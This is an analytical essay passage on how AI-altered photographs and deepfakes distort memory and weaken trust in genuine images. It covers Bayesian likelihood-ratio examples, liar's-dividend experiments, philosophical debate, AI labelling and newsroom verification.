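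Text can have a larger effect than the edited photographs did. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that misleading AI summaries of a video cut the accuracy of people's memories from 84% to 45%. The tests differed too much to compare strictly, but they suggest AI pictures are one of several effective ways to mislead someone about the past.

AI could still cause more false memories by making false pictures more common, since nobody now has to make each composite by hand, as Wade's team did.

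### What happens outside the laboratory

The detection experiments probably overstate how well people spot fakes in ordinary life. Participants knew that some pictures were fake and were asked to look for them, while someone scrolling through messages from friends usually has no such warning. But ordinary viewers also have information that participants lacked, such as who sent the picture and whether that person has lied before.

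The memory experiments may understate or overstate how much altered pictures distort memory in everyday life. People keep family photographs for decades and look at them repeatedly, which might strengthen a false detail far more than one viewing did. But they also know the people in the pictures and can ask others who were there, which might help them catch errors. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested people within minutes, on photographs of strangers, and did not examine how long the errors lasted or whether a correction would remove them.

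In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use. They watched 12 people in Sydney edit their own photographs with AI, then interviewed them. Each person brought pictures from about one, five and ten years earlier. The researchers asked whether they wanted to change anything to reflect how they had felt, to share the memory, to display the picture, or to match what they remembered.

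The participants cared more about "felt memory", Wu and colleagues' term for a picture that matches how an event felt, than about factual accuracy. They changed surroundings freely but generally refused edits that affected someone's identity, especially their face. These edits are very different from forgery because the person knows the picture is not real and values it anyway, an attitude quoted in the study's title. Editing also became a way of remembering, because people had to think about what the day had been like.

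This gives some support to Isaac Reynolds' argument that an edited photograph can be truer to memory than the original. But the study was small, and some of its questions invited people to put feeling first. It also did not measure whether participants' memories later changed, though Wu and colleagues warn that such edits can lose information and shift what people recall.

That risk is a problem for anyone who uses memory to judge a picture. Suppose a woman remembers a beach holiday as happy, though the sky was grey, and edits the photograph to make the sky blue. If she has forgotten the edit in ten years, she may remember good weather and take the photograph as proof. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that people who edit their own pictures may eventually forget doing so, but they left the question to future research.

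## Whether fakes weaken trust in genuine photographs

People can reject a genuine photograph as fake, the opposite mistake to that of the woman who takes her own edited blue sky as proof of good weather. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris, his opponent in that year's presidential election, had "A.I.'d" a photograph of the crowd that met her plane at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had been there, and news organisations' own photographs and videos showed them.

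So many cameras recorded the Detroit crowd that anyone could check the claim. A single photograph of a private dinner can't be checked against other recordings, so a viewer who can't examine the file has to judge how likely it is that someone faked it.

### How fakes lower the weight of a photograph

Suppose a colleague who stayed at home wants to know whether the director came to the dinner. Bayes' rule tells him how far a photograph of her at the table should change his mind:

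new odds = old odds × P(picture | she came) / P(picture | she stayed away)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. It compares how often such a picture would reach him if she had come with how often it would reach him if she hadn't. A ratio of 1 means the picture is no evidence either way.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. The director comes to 20% of dinners, so before he sees any picture, the odds that she attended are 1 to 4. Someone sends him a genuine photograph of her at 50% of the dinners she attends, and a convincing fake for 0.5% of those she misses. Over 1,000 dinners he would receive 100 genuine pictures and 4 fakes, so he could be 96% sure that a picture of her was genuine. The table shows how that figure changes as fakes become more common.

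| Chance of a fake when she stays away | Genuine pictures per 1,000 dinners | Fakes per 1,000 dinners | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she came, given a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 4 | 100 | 96% |
| 5% | 100 | 40 | 10 | 71% |
| 25% | 100 | 200 | 2 | 33% |
| 50% | 100 | 400 | 1 | 20% |

Every row includes the same 100 genuine photographs. Each still depends on what happened in the restaurant, but the colleague can't tell which pictures are genuine, so the fakes make all of them weaker evidence.

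Looking closely helps only a little. In one detection experiment, people caught 56% of AI edits but mistook 28% of real photographs for fakes. If the colleague did as well, a picture he judged genuine in the second row would be genuine about 80% of the time instead of 71%.

Fakes weaken genuine photographs most as evidence of surprising events. If the director came to 90% of dinners, a picture with a likelihood ratio of only 2 would still leave the colleague 95% sure, but he would have been 90% sure without it. People most need photographs when something unlikely has happened, such as a police officer attacking a bystander, but a picture that is weak evidence can't overcome their initial doubt.

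Trust in a genuine photograph depends less on the total number of fakes than on the chance that the event it shows was faked. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, points out that most deepfakes are pornographic, and argues that these give little reason to distrust a video of a politician giving a speech. He compares them to lies told at a used-car dealership, which give nobody a reason to distrust statements about unrelated matters.

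### Knowing who sent it

The source of a picture can change the result more than anything visible in it, so identical files can justify different levels of confidence. If the picture comes from a friend who would send a fake after only one in 1,000 of the dinners the director missed, the likelihood ratio is 500 and the colleague can be 99% sure. If it comes from an anonymous account with a grudge, which would post a fake after a quarter of such dinners, he can be only 33% sure.

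A second picture from an independent witness also helps, because the ratios multiply. Two pictures with a ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 100, which takes the colleague back to 96%. But a second picture from the same person may add almost nothing, since someone who faked one view of the table can easily generate another. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, identifies this as a difference between AI and earlier forgery. People could once test a doubtful recording by asking for another that agreed with it, but a forger with a machine-learning tool can now make one with little effort.

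### The liar's dividend

In 2019 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that dishonest people get from public awareness of fakes. Someone caught on camera can say the recording is fake, and the denial becomes more believable as fakes become more common. In the second row of the table, 29% of the pictures are fakes, so a director who attended but wants to deny it can plausibly say the picture is fake.

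People dismissed genuine images as fake before image generators existed. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen "fake photos" from 2012. AI has made it easier to say this about any recording. Wikipedia's *Liar's dividend* gives the example of Guy Reffitt, who was charged with bringing a handgun to the US Capitol during the January 2021 riot. His lawyer argued that evidence against him might be AI-generated.

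People who call a recording fake sometimes sincerely believe it is. In late 2018 Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared in a video after a stroke had kept him out of public view for months. Some opponents thought that he had died and that the army was using a deepfake to stay in power. Rini thinks the video was probably not a deepfake, since Bongo later reappeared, but says the accusation contributed to a failed coup. During the Iran war of 2026, according to another copy of the Wikipedia entry, AI videos became so common that people also mistook real videos for fakes, including one from Israel's prime minister.

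### Whether the excuse works

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested false denials in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, the politician either said nothing or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. In making that claim, the politician either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents.

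Both versions worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by an average of 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share of readers who would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat more favourable.

The same claims mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests showed a reliable benefit, of 0.14 standard deviations. In that test, run in November 2022, the politician blamed opponents. More people had heard of deepfakes by then (92%, up from 78% in early 2021), but the test also came just after an election, when party loyalty may have been unusually strong. Schiff and colleagues could not tell which of these mattered.

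In a separate experiment with written reports, alleging misinformation earned more support than apologising, but it did not reliably earn more than a plain denial.

A later experiment found that falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake can also help a politician. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants were asked to imagine they had found the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.4 and 4.1, while those who read an apology rated both at 3.0.

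Comparing the lie with an apology makes the lie look more effective, because an apology confirms the accusation. Without a group that saw no response or a plain denial, the experiment can't separate how much claiming "deepfake" helped from how much confessing hurt. Only about a sixth of the effect on leadership ratings came through a stronger belief that the video was fake. Still, the lie made people rate the genuine clips as more likely to have been manipulated, by 1.1 and 0.8 points on another seven-point scale.

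Grohmann and colleagues ran the experiment in early 2024, and false denials may work better now that realistic AI videos are common. Neither team tested still photographs. People have long known that photographs are easier to fake than video, so a denial might work better against a photograph, but these results don't show how large that effect would be.

Both teams also asked whether people trusted the media in general. A false claim of misinformation had no reliable effect on that trust compared with silence in the American experiments, or with an apology in the German one. Trust was already low among the Americans, as only 23% to 33% of those who saw no such claim said they trusted the media. In Germany, people who thought the genuine video was fake also tended to trust the media less, but this may be because distrustful people are quicker to suspect a fake. Experiments that test a single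 false claim are also a poor guide to what years of such claims might do.

### The dispute among philosophers

Philosophers disagree about whether fakes only make recordings less reliable or change the kind of evidence recordings provide. Don Fallis takes the first view in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). He had already argued, in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), that videos will carry less information once convincing fakes are cheap and easy to make.

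His model comes from biology. Harmless king snakes have stripes like those of venomous coral snakes, so a predator that sees the stripes learns less about the danger than it would if only coral snakes had them. He measures information by the likelihood ratio used in the dinner example. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022) illustrates his view with a video of a politician committing a crime, which is 90% likely to be true before deepfakes and 50% likely afterwards. The odds fall from 9:1 to 1:1. If viewers' prior opinion of the politician hasn't changed, the video's likelihood ratio has fallen to a ninth of what it was.

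Harris discusses Fallis's further conclusion that someone who believes a genuine video may have a true belief but not knowledge, because the same habit of believing videos would often have led to a false belief.

Regina Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" because they keep what people say honest. Sometimes a recording exposes a lie, as when a tape showed that Richard Nixon had ordered interference in the Watergate investigation. More often, she argues, people tell the truth about public events because they know someone may have recorded them. She fears that if any recording can be dismissed, this incentive will weaken, and a recording will be like any other testimony, only as reliable as the person who supplies it.

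Rini considers the objection that Photoshop should have had this effect on photographs decades ago, and gives several reasons to expect worse from deepfakes. One is that video with sound grips people more than still pictures do, but that can't explain why AI photographs would do more harm than Photoshop did. Her point that forgers can supply a second recording applies equally to photographs.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that recordings were never an independent check on human honesty. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed and maintain it, and a newspaper reader similarly relies on photographers, editors and the rules they follow. On this view, people trust news photographs largely because the profession punishes those who fake them. Deepfakes lead to more violations of these rules, but the rules can survive many violations.

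There is some historical support for Habgood-Coote's view. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold double exposures as photographs of ghosts, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Over the following decades, newspapers routinely altered pictures by hand. According to Habgood-Coote, this changed as press photographers adopted a professional commitment to truth and began using "faker" as an insult, even though cameras had not become harder to cheat with.

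But the recovery took decades. Habgood-Coote was also writing at a time when making a convincing deepfake took skill, computing power and many pictures of the victim. Someone with an ordinary phone can now add a syringe to a photograph in about a minute.

The same change weakens part of Atencia-Linares and Artiga's argument. They say that animal signals stay reliable partly because faking them takes effort, and that in 2022 a false photograph still took more effort than an honest one. Other safeguards they describe, such as the punishment of cheats, do not depend on effort. They also argue that trusting photographs can make sense even when most are fake, provided that mistakes do little harm. That is true of believing a false video of a cat, but believing a false picture of a colleague with a syringe could make that person lose their job.

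One argument is that fakes deceive people only while enough photographs are genuine for people to trust them. It compares fakes to harmless king snakes, whose stripes protect them by resembling those of venomous coral snakes. If king snakes became too common, predators would ignore the stripes, so the number of mimics tends to settle at a level where the signal still works. But this argument leaves out the liar's dividend. Although forgers lose when people stop believing photographs, a politician caught on camera gains because he can dismiss the picture as fake.

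Fallis and Habgood-Coote disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, because both accept that fakes make recordings less reliable to some degree. Professional rules keep the chance of a fake low for newspaper pictures, but they don't bind anonymous accounts. If that is right, a growing number of fakes should weaken unsourced photographs as evidence much more than sourced ones.

### What an AI label changes

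A label could give viewers some of the information that an unsourced picture lacks. Whether it helps them tell true pictures from false ones depends on which pictures get the same label. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 pictures that users present as photographs. Of these, 700 involved no AI, and 200 are real photographs with harmless AI retouching, such as the removal of a dust spot. Another 50 are real photographs altered to show something false, and the last 50 are false scenes generated entirely by AI. Without labels, a viewer who picks a picture at random has a 10% chance of seeing something false.

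The results below assume that the platform detects 80% of the pictures that involve AI and never labels the others. The last row is the same whether the platform uses one label or two.

| Label | Pictures | Pictures that show something false | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label for any use of AI | 240 | 80 | 33% |
| "AI-generated", for full synthesis only | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| "AI-edited", for retouched and altered photographs | 200 | 40 | 20% |
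| No label | 760 | 20 | 3% |

In this example, the label for full synthesis is very informative, but the label for edited photographs is not, because it covers both the dust spot and the false syringe. A viewer who ignores the edited label will believe 40 false pictures, and one who rejects everything under it will reject four honest photographs for every false one. A single label for all AI has much the same fault. Splitting "AI-edited" into retouching and content changes would help more than enlarging the warning, though it would require software that can identify which edits matter.

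Labels also give viewers good reason to trust unlabelled pictures more, because an unlabelled picture is now 97% likely to be honest, up from 90%. Viewers who do so will also be more likely to believe the 20 fakes that the platform missed.

These figures hold only if viewers respond to a label exactly as much as they should, and the experiments give reasons to doubt that they do. Nightingale's participants judged more genuine pictures to be altered when they had to search every picture for an alteration. The deepfake claim in the German experiment worked like a false label, making people more suspicious of a real recording even though the person making the claim had the most to gain. In the MIT experiment, the label "enhanced" did not prevent false memories. A vague warning can therefore leave some viewers deceived and make others doubt genuine pictures.

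### An altered photograph from the White House

The White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong had no label, and it came from an account that many people would expect to publish accurate photographs. After critics pointed out that she had not cried, Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, wrote on X that the "memes will continue", and Abigail Jackson, the deputy press secretary, shared a post mocking the criticism.

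David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, said in Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026) that calling the picture a meme seemed to be an attempt to pass it off as a joke, presumably to protect the White House from criticism. He found the picture's purpose "much more ambiguous" than that of the administration's earlier cartoons.

Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, defended the post by saying that people who spend all their time online would recognise it as a meme at once. But he added that grandparents might not, and that they might ask their children or grandchildren about the picture because it looks real. By his account, then, some viewers could believe the picture showed real tears at the arrest.

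Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, said that an altered picture from a credible source "crystallizes an idea of what's happening" instead of showing what is happening. He thought the government was eroding the trust people should be able to place in its information. Ramesh Srinivasan of the University of California, Los Angeles, feared that such posts make other powerful people feel permitted to share unlabelled AI content. Neither presented measurements of public trust, and the posts could do little to reduce trust among people who already distrusted the White House.

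The arithmetic does support their concern for anyone who had trusted the account. A viewer might have trusted it as much as the friend in the dinner example, whose picture justified 99% confidence. If the viewer now puts the chance of a fake at 5%, confidence in a similar picture should fall to 71%, even when the picture is genuine. The next person shown doing something wrong in an official photograph can also point to Levy Armstrong's tears and say that the government alters its pictures.

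The case also poses a problem for Habgood-Coote's account. The *Los Angeles Times* dismissed Brian Walski and printed his original frames, which gave readers a reason to keep trusting its other photographs, whereas the White House mocked the complaint. Viewers could prove the alteration because Kristi Noem's account had posted the original first, so the check depended on another part of the same administration.

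### How investigators verify a picture

To check whether a picture is authentic, reporters who specialise in visual investigations search for an earlier copy, work out where and when someone took it, and compare it with other footage and satellite images. They rarely rely on looking at the picture alone. In effect, they collect several pieces of evidence whose likelihood ratios multiply, as with the two independent witnesses at the dinner.

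In *When seeing is no longer believing*, Abu-Fadel (2026) summarises the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s interviews with such investigators. Henk van Ess, a verification expert, is particularly worried about "hybrid" images, which are authentic except for one detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform. Investigators using traditional detective work may correctly identify the street, date and weather without checking the badge. A program that scores the whole image may also miss it, because nearly everything in the frame came from a camera. Van Ess says investigators who rely on only one of these methods will probably fail.

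Genuine footage can also lead investigators to different conclusions. After an explosion at Gaza City's Al-Ahli hospital complex in October 2023, news organisations examined the same bystander footage and disagreed about what it showed. The Associated Press amended its analysis when new videos appeared but kept its overall assessment. *The New York Times* later acknowledged problems with its early coverage. Malachy Browne of the *Times* concluded that graphics and open-source material can't replace getting the reporting right.

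Investigators also have less material to check a picture against. Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* said far less open-source footage comes out of Iran and Gaza than came out of Syria and Ukraine. In April 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East. Google then briefly added a tool to Google Earth that could generate false satellite views, and withdrew it after criticism.

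Imogen Piper of *The Washington Post* said synthetic media is eroding trust in images, so journalists increasingly have to prove that real pictures are real as well as expose fakes. Provenance data can help if the camera recorded it and nobody has removed it. Otherwise, verification takes time and, increasingly, money. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at *The Guardian*, said an investigator once needed little more than a laptop and a phone but may now need expensive software. Even so, some newsrooms are cutting back, and the BBC recently closed its social media investigations unit.
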